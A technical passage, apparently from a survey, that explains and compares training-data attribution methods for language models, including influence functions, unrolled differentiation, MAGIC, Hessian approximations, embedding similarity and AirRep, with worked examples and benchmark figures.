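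Researchers usually make two repairs. The first, damping, adds a small positive number λ to every curvature, so the method inverts H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.1, the score of 1,000 drops to about 10. The second replaces H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. G never has negative curvature because the next-token loss is convex in the logits.

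Koh and Liang tried damping on a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters without each image, rather than retraining from scratch.

### What damped influence functions estimate

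*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence-function estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The first arises because the influence-function formula describes a model that continues training from its trained parameters, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts over. The second comes from damping, which discourages the parameters from moving far. The third is that training has not converged, so a retrained model also changes because it trains for longer. The other two are the error of the first-order approximation and the error of the numerical method that inverts the Hessian. The first three parts were the largest in every network tested.

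Bae and colleagues therefore define a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the trained parameters and f(θ, xᵢ) the model's outputs on training example i. The PBRF is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(d, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data. D is the Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss at the new outputs and a straight-line extension of the loss from the old ones. For the next-token loss, minimizing this term means training the model on its own predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. The second term makes the model worse at predicting d, and the last keeps the parameters close to θˢ. When ε is zero, θˢ is the exact solution even if training stopped early.

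The damped formula with the Gauss–Newton Hessian is the first-order approximation of this response, so *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as exact influence for a different object. For a full deletion, though, the error from the first-order approximation remains.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three kinds of ground truth on MNIST. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained parameters | PBRF |
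|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network had only 20 deletions of randomly chosen images, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is clear. The estimates had essentially no relation to the results of retraining from scratch. In a two-layer language model, the largest part of the mismatch came from stopping before convergence. Stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, reduced every part of the mismatch. Removing more examples sharply increased the first-order error.

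For the Curie query, a damped influence function therefore estimates how the answer would change if someone edited the trained model to fit a page less well while changing everything else as little as possible. Bae and colleagues argue that this estimate is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is a poor guide to whether a model that had never seen the page would still answer "Warsaw". *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the damped Gauss–Newton formula to large language models and uses shortcuts to limit how many documents it must score.

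### One formula for TracIn and influence functions

TracIn and influence functions both follow from a formula for how a change at one training step affects the final model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) starts from this formula.

Suppose that training with plain gradient descent skips document d at step t. With b documents in a batch, the parameters after that step differ from the original ones by δ = (ηₜ/b) ∇L(d, θₜ). The next step now starts from a slightly different place, where the batch's gradient differs by about Hₜ₊₁δ. Subtracting the learning rate times this difference leaves a shift of

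δ − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁δ = (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) δ

Every later step multiplies the shift by another such factor. Let Pₜ stand for the product of all the factors from step t + 1 to the end. The dot product with the query's final gradient then gives the estimated effect of removing d:

effect of removing d ≈ Σ (ηₜ/b) ∇L(q, θ_T) · Pₜ ∇L(d, θₜ), over steps t that used d

This calculation, called unrolling, does not require training to have converged. If every Hessian is set to zero, Pₜ becomes the identity and only a sum of gradient products remains. This sum is the simplified HyDRA score, which is closely related to TracIn.

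The two-weight model from the discussion of TracIn shows how the product changes the estimate. When the model trained on two copies of one example, removing either copy raised the query's loss by 0.10, but the version without Hessians estimated 0.16 for the first copy. The later step's factor halves the first copy's gradient, from (−1, −2) to (−0.5, −1), because if the first copy were removed, the step on the second copy would make up half of the missing update. The estimate becomes 0.08, the same as for the second copy. The remaining error of 0.02 comes from the curvature of the query's own loss.

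To get from the same formula to influence functions, suppose that training stays near a stable minimum, where the Hessian, the learning rate and the document's gradient hardly change. Each step uses d with probability b/n, so the expected total shift is

(η/n) [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …] ∇L(d)

For ordinary numbers, 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) when r is between −1 and 1. By the same rule, the matrices in the brackets add up to (ηH)⁻¹ if every curvature is between 0 and 2/η. The learning rates cancel, leaving (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(d), the influence function.

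Real training stops after some number of steps K. In a direction with curvature σ, the sum of the first K terms multiplies the gradient by (1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ)/σ instead of 1/σ. Here are the multipliers for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps:

| Curvature σ | Inverse, 1/σ | After 100 steps | Damped inverse, 1/(σ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
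| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | 10 |

In steep directions, training has time to converge and the multiplier matches the inverse. In flat directions, the multiplier cannot exceed ηK, which is 10 here. A damped inverse with λ = 1/(ηK) behaves almost the same way. Damping therefore approximates the effect of limited training, in addition to being numerically convenient, and the formula suggests a value for λ, which developers otherwise tune by hand.

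### Following the training run

Applying the unrolled formula exactly requires the parameters at every training step and a multiplication by the Hessian at each one. Bae, Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average Hessian and gradients as constant within each.

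For a document used in one segment, SOURCE applies the multiplier for a finite number of steps. It then multiplies the result by about exp(−ηKσ) for each later segment, where K is the number of steps in that segment. This factor is close to zero in steep directions, where later training erases the document's effect, and close to one in flat directions, where the effect persists. SOURCE can therefore estimate how a pretraining document affects a model that has since been fine-tuned, whereas a standard influence function cannot separate the two stages.

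In the experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments. It takes the compute of an ordinary influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints, but a faster version averages the parameters within each segment and needs only one calculation per segment. The models had between 560,000 and 120 million parameters and included GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. With a single trained model, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task. On networks trained for only three passes over noisy data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, as expected given that they rely on convergence, and SOURCE did better than both. All the methods did much worse when the test removed only one example.

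*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximations by differentiating through the whole training run. It gives every document a weight, normally 1, and computes the derivative of the query's loss with respect to all the weights at once. It starts with the query's gradient at the final parameters and goes backwards through training. At each step, it restores the optimizer's state and the batch, records each document's contribution, and carries the gradient back through the update. The state includes Adam's running averages, so the result accounts for the optimizer exactly. The algorithm saves a small number of states and recomputes the others from them.

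In short training runs, MAGIC predicts the effect of removing training data far better than earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instruction data, then retrained it without random 1% subsets. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and an influence function did no better than guessing. On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best alternative about 0.25. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of removed data rose to 20%, because its first-order estimate is less reliable far from the original dataset.

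These tests kept the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. MAGIC predicts what would have happened to one particular model, which removes the random variation that limits other forms of attribution. To estimate the average effect over possible runs, a developer must repeat the calculation for several runs. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights have proportionate effects, and many standard procedures are not. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and attribute only the data that comes afterwards.

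MAGIC needs the compute of three to five training runs per query. With a single query on CIFAR-10, it was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK and the influence function, which use most of their compute up front, regardless of the number of queries. For a thousand queries, however, MAGIC would need the compute of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

Long training runs can also make the scores overflow. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic and tried to apply MAGIC to all 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backwards, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but the LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, each with 12 retrained subsets, and neither result was distinguishable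 from chance.

The method worked well over short windows. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model and attributed only the next 100 steps from each. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. Gradient products from a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retraining tests. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when a window was extended to 400 steps, although those tests also changed the batch size. Exact derivatives can therefore predict the effect of removing training data over a short stretch of training and still fail to do so over a complete pretraining run.

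The rankings also depended on the training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the rankings of the same 512-token blocks had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. But in each run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

The computation per query may be easier to reduce. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that MAGIC's backward pass is linear. If the pass starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of their scores. A few well-chosen sums can approximate the separate scores when the queries depend on similar documents. Each backward pass also needs an extra forward calculation. In tests on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model,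 the two resulting algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, outperformed other ways of using the same number of passes. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless left MAGIC and SOURCE out of its comparison of attribution methods because both scale poorly to many queries.

### Substitutes for the full Hessian

Methods that work from a single checkpoint need some version of the inverse Hessian, but a large model's Hessian is too big to store. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for the 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues studied, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up 256 million terabytes at four bytes per entry. The time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

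Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹∇L(q) without building the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by vectors. For one example's loss, each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. One of their two procedures sums the same kind of series that links unrolling to influence functions. The developer solves for H⁻¹∇L(q) once per query and takes its dot product with every document's gradient. Full gradients are too large to store, so each new query would require computing all the documents' gradients again.

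A better arrangement for many queries is to split the correction evenly between the two sides:

∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(d) = (H^(−½) ∇L(q)) · (H^(−½) ∇L(d))

Each text now has its own corrected vector, which a developer can compress, store and reuse. Producing these vectors requires a substitute for H whose inverse square root takes little compute to apply.

The simplest substitute keeps only the diagonal, one number per parameter. Adam and related optimizers already maintain a suitable estimate, V, which is the running average of each parameter's squared gradient. Chang and colleagues divide every gradient by √V, entry by entry. This prevents a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the scores and is equivalent to using the diagonal of a Gauss–Newton Hessian.

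Dividing both gradients by √V also brings the scores closer to how the model trained, since Adam divides its steps by √V. Matching Adam, however, would require dividing only the training document's gradient. Correcting both gradients divides their product by V, so the score discounts parameters with large gradients more heavily than Adam does.

A diagonal approximation of the Hessian ignores interactions between parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its Hessian has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 off the diagonal. The loss then curves steeply when both parameters rise together (a curvature of 1.9) and gently when one rises as the other falls (0.1). For a query gradient of (1, 0), documents with gradients (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5) score 1 and 0.5 under the diagonal approximation. The full Hessian reverses their order, with scores of 0.53 and 5.

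TRAK, Park and colleagues' method, captures such interactions after using a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter vector. It replaces the Hessian with ΦᵀΦ, the autocorrelation of the compressed gradients, where each row of Φ is the compressed gradient of one training example. ΦᵀΦ is large in directions where many documents have large gradients, so its inverse gives those directions less weight. The reasoning is that when the loss is a negative log-probability and the model's predictions fit the data well, the average product of a gradient with itself approximates the curvature.

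Chang and colleagues combine both corrections in their method, TrackStar. They divide the gradient by √V before projecting it, because projection mixes the parameters and would prevent them from correcting outliers individually. Then they apply an autocorrelation matrix in the compressed space of 65,536 dimensions, keeping only blocks along its diagonal to make it manageable.

They also depart from the curvature argument by mixing a matrix estimated from the queries, with a weight of 0.90 or 0.99, into the one estimated from pretraining documents. This suppresses gradient directions that all the prompts share. When they used pretraining documents alone, texts that merely resembled the wording of the prompts kept appearing among the top results. In their tests on factual queries, they found the corrections critical at scale.

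K-FAC uses the structure of the network instead of a random projection. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient with respect to its outputs. K-FAC computes a matrix A of correlations among the inputs and a matrix S of correlations among the output gradients. It then approximates the layer's block of the Hessian by the Kronecker product of A and S, a large matrix containing every product of an entry of A and an entry of S. Correcting a gradient matrix M then only requires computing S⁻¹MA⁻¹. The approximation assumes that the inputs and output gradients vary independently and that layers do not interact.

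EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures afresh how large the gradients are along each one, which takes another pass over the training data. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the storage compares as follows:

| Approximation | What it represents | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian block | every pair of weights | 280 trillion |
| Diagonal | each weight separately | 17 million |
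| K-FAC | correlations among inputs and among output gradients | 34 million |
| EK-FAC | the same directions with remeasured sizes | 50 million |

In theory, EK-FAC should be the most faithful of these substitutes, but it is less certain that this improves attribution. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from its additional pass, and used K-FAC in their controlled comparison with TrackStar.

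### Sampling instead of inverting

All these substitutes involve inverting some matrix. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) avoids this by sampling. The method starts from a trained model and takes noisy gradient steps through nearby parameter settings with low training loss, recording the losses on the document and the query at each setting. A document scores highly if its loss tends to rise and fall with the query's, meaning the two losses have a positive covariance.

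Near a well-behaved minimum, this gives nearly the same ranking as an influence function. The sampled parameters vary widely in flat directions and little in steep ones, so their covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse Hessian. The covariance still exists when the Hessian has no inverse. The 2025 version of the paper reports that the method matches the best classical influence functions and that the compute it needs grows more slowly with model size. It is best suited to a small number of targeted queries because it doesn't require a compute-intensive matrix fit beforehand.

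Kreer and colleagues report that the method scales to about 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens, about 3,200 times as many. How to choose the sampler's settings is also an open question. These settings determine how far the samples stray from the trained model, and hence what the scores measure.

### Long documents and unit normalization

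Correcting for curvature does not remove the effect of a document's overall gradient size. Chang and colleagues sum the gradients of all the tokens in a text, so longer texts tend to have larger gradients. The gradient of a 2,000-token text would be 100 times as large as that of a 20-token text if the tokens' gradients all pointed the same way, and about 10 times as large if they pointed in unrelated directions. Long documents can therefore rank highly for many unrelated queries, like the unusual, badly predicted examples that distort TracIn's rankings.

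The standard remedy is unit normalization, which scales each vector to length one. For a query gradient of (2, 1), it reverses the order of these two documents:

| Document | Gradient | Length | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| B | (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 0.45 |

Document B has the largest dot product because its gradient is so long, although that gradient shares nothing with the larger part of the query's gradient.

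TrackStar normalizes gradients after correcting them. The length of a document's corrected gradient is the square root of the document's estimated influence on itself, so normalization divides each influence score by that amount. Chang and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to relative influence, which ranks documents by how much they change the query's loss for a given overall change in the model's losses. Documents that affect the model's losses broadly therefore lose their advantage over documents that specifically affect the query's loss.

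The size of a gradient partly reflects a document's real effect on training, however. During pretraining, developers usually average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so a long document contributes more to a step than a short one. Unlike the first-order formulas, cosine similarities don't estimate a change in loss, so adding them up over several documents doesn't estimate the effect of removing those documents together.

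Normalization can also favour very short texts. Suppose one document consists only of the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and another contains that sentence and 99 others on unrelated subjects. Each sentence contributes a gradient of length one, all 100 gradients are perpendicular to each other, and the query's gradient equals that of the Curie sentence. Both documents then have a dot product of 1 with the query. But the longer document's gradient has length √100 = 10, so its cosine similarity with the query is 0.1, while the short document's is 1.0. The short document ranks higher even though a small training step on either document's summed gradient, at the same learning rate, would lower the query's loss by about the same amount.

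## Embedding similarity and what it assumes

Embedding-based methods replace the gradient with a vector that takes much less computation. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each document in the corpus into an embedding of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The method does this once and stores the results. The same encoder then embeds each query, and the method ranks the documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's, usually by cosine similarity. No step in the basic version involves a loss or a training run.

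### Which vector to compare

A language model already computes a vector of activations, called a hidden state, at every layer for each token it processes. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) represent a text by the last layer's hidden state at its last token, a method known as RepSim. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last position takes in the whole text. But that hidden state also determines the model's probabilities for the next token, so it may depend on how the text ends as much as on what the text is about.

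Another option is to average the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens. Sun and colleagues test this under the name RDS. For a model with half a billion parameters, their vector has 896 entries, whereas a full gradient has one entry per parameter. Averaging gives every token equal weight, so a 20-token sentence about Curie's birth contributes 1% of the average for a 2,000-token page.

The encoder can also be a separate model trained to compare texts. Sun and colleagues use GTE-Small, which has 30 million parameters and produces vectors of 384 numbers. Its training data came from tasks such as retrieval and clustering, which work better when texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Schoenegger and Roth use two embedding models with 8 billion parameters each.

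BM25 needs no neural network at all. For each word in the query, it counts how often the word appears in the document, f, and adds

idf × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × relative length))

Relative length is the document's length divided by the average document length in the corpus. The constants k and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. Idf measures how rare the word is. If n of the N documents contain the word, a common formula is idf = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)).

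Suppose that in a corpus of a million pages, 500 contain "Curie", 2,000 contain "Warsaw", 100,000 contain "born" and 950,000 contain "in". On a page of average length that uses each word once, these words add 7.6, 6.2, 2.3 and 0.05 to the score. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, so ten mentions of "Curie" would add 14.9, less than twice as much as one. The formula handles paraphrase poorly. A page stating that the discoverer of radium came from the Polish capital scores close to zero because it shares no informative word with the query.

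### What closeness has to stand in for

All these methods assume that closeness indicates influence. This is plausible, since training on a text often helps a model predict similar texts, but the calculation doesn't test it. A biography of Curie published after training ended would score as highly as one from the training set, and all four copies of the Curie page would get the same score. A low or negative similarity doesn't identify an opponent either, because unrelated texts can be far apart without one harming predictions on the other.

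Rankings from BM25 or an external encoder such as GTE-Small also don't depend on the model being explained. They would be the same whatever the model's size, and even if it had never been trained. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa et al., 2020) tests for this dependence by ranking the training examples once with a trained classifier and once with a randomly initialized one, then measuring the correlation between the two rankings. Any method that uses only the inputs fails, because its two rankings are identical and have a correlation of exactly 1.

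The cosine similarity of last-layer hidden states passed the test on all six datasets. Combining the hidden states of all layers failed on two of them, where the correlation was above 0.7, so the ranking depended largely on something other than what the network had learned. Passing the test shows only that a ranking depends on the model, which is a much weaker property than measuring influence.

Some developers of embedding-based methods claim to measure only similarity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that retrieves training examples using the same encoder that feeds its predictions. The paper presents the results as similarity "in the model's own geometry" and explicitly does not claim to measure training influence, which it says would require approximating the effect of retraining.

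### The part of the gradient that embeddings keep

Embedding similarity is nevertheless related to gradient methods through the output layer, where the product of two gradients splits into two factors, as described in the discussion of TracIn.

For a single next-token prediction, the logits are Wh, where h is the last hidden state and W is the output layer's weight matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is the prediction error, r = p − e, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0s elsewhere. This error is negative for the correct token and positive for all the others. The weight in row i and column j multiplies hⱼ and feeds into logit i, so its gradient is rᵢhⱼ.

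For a second prediction with error r′ and hidden state h′, the dot product of the two gradients is

Σᵢⱼ (rᵢhⱼ)(r′ᵢh′ⱼ) = (Σᵢ rᵢr′ᵢ)(Σⱼ hⱼh′ⱼ) = (r · r′)(h · h′)

The gradient score is therefore the similarity of the prediction errors multiplied by the similarity of the hidden states. RepSim and related methods use only the similarity of the hidden states.

To see what this loses, suppose a model is choosing between two completions, "Warsaw" and "Kraków". For the query "Marie Curie was born in", its hidden state is (2, 1) and it gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.6. Two training sentences begin "Marie Curie's birthplace was", but one continues with "Warsaw" and the other with "Kraków". Because the sentences are identical up to the city, the model predicts it from the same hidden state in both, say (1, 2), and gives "Warsaw" the same probability, say 0.7.

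The query's error, listing "Warsaw" first, is (−0.4, 0.4). The errors for the two training sentences are (−0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, −0.7).

| Training sentence ends in | Cosine of hidden states | Product of errors | Product of hidden states | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.8 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Kraków | 0.8 | −0.56 | 4 | −2.24 |

The embeddings score the two sentences equally. The gradient makes the true sentence a proponent and the false one an opponent. The opponent is strong because a completion to which the model assigns low probability produces a larger gradient. An embedding taken after the city name could distinguish the sentences, but they still differ by only one word, and embedding similarity has no rule for treating the false one as an opponent.

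When there are more than two possible completions, a training sentence can be a proponent of an answer different from its own. Suppose a model wrongly gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, and "Warsaw" and "Kraków" 0.1 each, for two prompts with the same hidden state. The dot product of the error vectors for "Warsaw" and "Kraków" is then 0.64 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.46. This is positive, so the "Kraków" sentence counts as a proponent of "Warsaw", because training on either sentence lowers the probability of "Paris".

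For whole texts, the output-layer gradient is an average over positions, so the score is the average of (r · r′)(h · h′) over every pair of positions, one from each text. The dot product of two averaged hidden states is the average of h · h′ over the same pairs. The dot product of averaged embeddings, before normalization, therefore equals the output-layer gradient score with every error product r · r′ set to 1. It also leaves out the gradients of all earlier layers.

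Embedding similarity avoids the saturation problem because it compares hidden states and leaves out the errors. A page that states a fact can stay near the top of the ranking at the final checkpoint, even if the model already predicts the fact confidently.

Hanawa and colleagues tested how often the top-ranked training example had the same class as the test example, using small classifiers of images, text and tabular data. The classes matched 99.6% of the time on average when examples were ranked by the cosine similarity of their gradients, compared with 88.8% for last-layer hidden states. The advantage of gradients is partly automatic, because they depend on the prediction error, which is calculated from the label.

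They then randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, retrained, and tested whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the query. Gradient cosine again did better than hidden-state cosine, at 75.3% against 63.6%. The similarity of the errors alone did about as well as chance because it can only separate the two merged labels, so the finer distinctions must have come from the rest of the gradient. Raw dot products of gradients or hidden states did badly because a few examples with very long vectors ranked first for many unrelated queries.

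### When a sum of similarities is exact

A model's output is exactly a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples if the output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a weight matrix W, training includes a penalty λ‖W‖², and training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*.

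The proof takes two lines. With n training examples, the gradient with respect to W is zero when

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢhᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0, so W = −(1/(2λn)) Σᵢ rᵢhᵢᵀ

Here rᵢhᵢᵀ is the matrix containing every product of an entry of the error and an entry of the hidden state. Multiplying W by the query's hidden state gives its logits:

Wh_q = Σᵢ αᵢ (hᵢ · h_q), where αᵢ = −rᵢ/(2λn)

Each term is a training example's contribution, called its representer value. The coefficient αᵢ has one entry for each possible output, positive for the example's own label and negative for the others. A similar example therefore raises the logit being explained if it has that logit's label, and lowers it otherwise. In one case from Yeh, Kim and colleagues, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The training images that most lowered the antelope logit showed antelopes together with other animals, and were labelled as the other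 animals.

Even here, similarity alone isn't enough, because the exact formula weights each similarity by the training example's error. An exact decomposition also doesn't predict how removing an example would change the prediction. For example, suppose a model with one weight w predicts wx and is trained on two copies of x = 1, y = 1, with half the squared error as its loss and λ = 0.25. The best weight is 2/3, and each copy contributes 1/3 to the prediction for x = 1. Deleting one copy leaves the average loss function unchanged, so the weight stays at 2/3 and the prediction stays the same.

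Most networks don't satisfy these conditions, so Yeh, Kim and colleagues refit the output layer of an existing network, with the penalty, to reproduce the original's predictions. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the refitted outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. Garima and colleagues object that the refitted model is a different model, and that the method explains a prediction's score but not its loss. The method also treats the hidden states as given, although the training data shaped them too. For a language model, the sum would run over every token position in the corpus, not over documents.

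### A dispute over hidden states

Li and colleagues argue that hidden states are a better guide than influence functions for large language models. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In each test, they treated training examples of the same kind as the query as the truly influential ones. They compared RepSim with a plain gradient product and two influence-function approximations, LiSSA and DataInf. For Llama 2, this is how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind:

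| Kind of example to find | RepSim | Best of the three gradient-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (20 of 250 examples) | 97.7% | 7.3% |
| Same emotion | 88.5% | 33.2% |
| Same sentence transformation | 100% | 39.0% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem | 100% | 99.0% |
| Same backdoor trigger (five triggers) | 100% | 42.6% |

RepSim did less well below the top result. On Mistral, its top 20 results contained on average only 16.1% of the 20 harmful examples. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections produced better models for the emotion and sentence-transformation tasks, and all methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

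Sun and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, RDS had an average LDS of 3.86 out of a possible 100 and scored below 2 on three of the four datasets. Gradient-based methods averaged between 11 and 18.

The two studies use different models, data and ways of pooling hidden states, but the biggest difference is what they measure. Testing whether a method finds examples of the same kind measures similarity, and assumes that similar examples are the influential ones. The LDS measures whether scores predict the results of retraining. These two measures can give very different results. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on Tulu, a mixture of instruction datasets, GTE-Small and a small version of the gradient method LoGra both found examples from the query's source with 76.6% accuracy, but their LDS figures were 1.14 and 10.16 respectively.

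The choice of gradient method matters too. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, tested how well several methods found 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations, with a 1-billion-parameter model as the target. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. DataInf scored lower than RepSim (0.152 against 0.404), as it did in Li and colleagues' tests. But *LESS*, which compares the directions of gradients and ignores their lengths, scored 0.659. So some of what Li and colleagues attribute to influence functions in general may be due to the particular versions they tested.

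Li and colleagues also give a more fundamental reason for the failure, which is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data raised the rate at which Llama 2 complied with harmful requests by about 90 percentage points, while benign data barely affected it, yet both moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13. But influence functions depend on the direction of a change as well as its size, and the two datasets moved the parameters in quite different directions. The fine-tuned models ended up 0.18 apart, which is about the distance between the ends of two perpendicular steps of length 0.13 from the same starting point.

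### AirRep: training the encoder on retraining results

If ordinary embeddings predict the effects of retraining poorly, one remedy is to train an encoder to predict them. Sun and colleagues' method, AirRep, adjusts an existing encoder, GTE-Small, so that its scores match the measured effects of fine-tuning on different sets of examples.

To get these measurements, they draw 100,000 training examples and 10,000 validation examples from a large dataset. They then draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples from the training examples, fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B separately on each subset, and record each model's loss on every validation example. They reverse the sign of the losses, so that higher means better, and rescale them for each validation example, because some examples are harder than others. Repeating the whole procedure 100 times gives 10,000 fine-tuned models.

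The encoder then learns to rank subsets. For a validation example q and two subsets, of which the first gave the lower loss, the training loss is

−w log σ(f₁ − f₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the encoder's scores for the subsets, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the term after w is 0.69. The term falls to 0.13 if the better subset scores 2 higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The weight w is the measured difference between the subsets, capped at 5. Differences below 0.1 get no weight, since random variation between fine-tuning runs could easily have produced them.

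A subset's score has to combine the scores of its 1,000 examples. Most methods add them up, but AirRep uses a weighted average known as attention pooling. If sᵢ is the dot product of example i's embedding with the query's, then

f = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ, where αᵢ = exp|sᵢ| / Σⱼ exp|sⱼ|

Examples with strong positive or negative scores dominate, and the many irrelevant ones contribute little. Here is the effect for a group of three:

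| Individual scores | Sum | Plain average | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |

The second relevant example adds only 0.2, which resembles the diminishing returns from the repeated Curie pages. But the formula doesn't measure repetition, so a second example that taught the model something entirely new would add just as little if it had the same score. For a single document the weight is 1, so AirRep ranks individual documents by dot product.

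Sun and colleagues trained separate encoders on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, and UltraChat, a set of conversations. They tested them on held-out FLAN examples and three other fine-tuning datasets. These are the LDS results for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Method | Numbers per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 384 | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |
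| LoGra | 18,432 | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| *LESS* | 8,196 | 16.40 | 9.59 | 13.02 | 25.63 | 16.16 |
| TracIn | 18,432 | 14.75 | 9.21 | 10.75 | 10.60 | 11.33 |
| TF-IDF | – | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 | 9.98 |
| GTE-Small | 384 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| RDS | 896 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 | 3.86 |

LoGra is an influence-function method that compresses gradients. TF-IDF is a word-matching formula similar to BM25. In this comparison, TracIn uses only the final checkpoint and compresses and normalizes the gradients.

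AirRep's average is well ahead, but more than half of its lead over LoGra comes from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. Without SafeRLHF, AirRep averages 19.6 and LoGra 15.7, and the two score almost the same on Tulu. GTE-Small and TF-IDF also do far better on SafeRLHF than on the other datasets, probably because wording and topic reveal much about which answers are unsafe.

Most of AirRep's improvement over GTE-Small comes from training the encoder, which raised the average from 7.65 to 19.82 with plain averaging over each group. Attention pooling added another 6.41, but adding the same pooling to GTE-Small or LoGra without further training barely helped. AirRep was also trained on the same kind of measurement that the test uses, the loss of a small model fine-tuned on random subsets. Its results are therefore good evidence that an embedding can contain information about influence,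 but weaker evidence that AirRep would be the best method on a different test.

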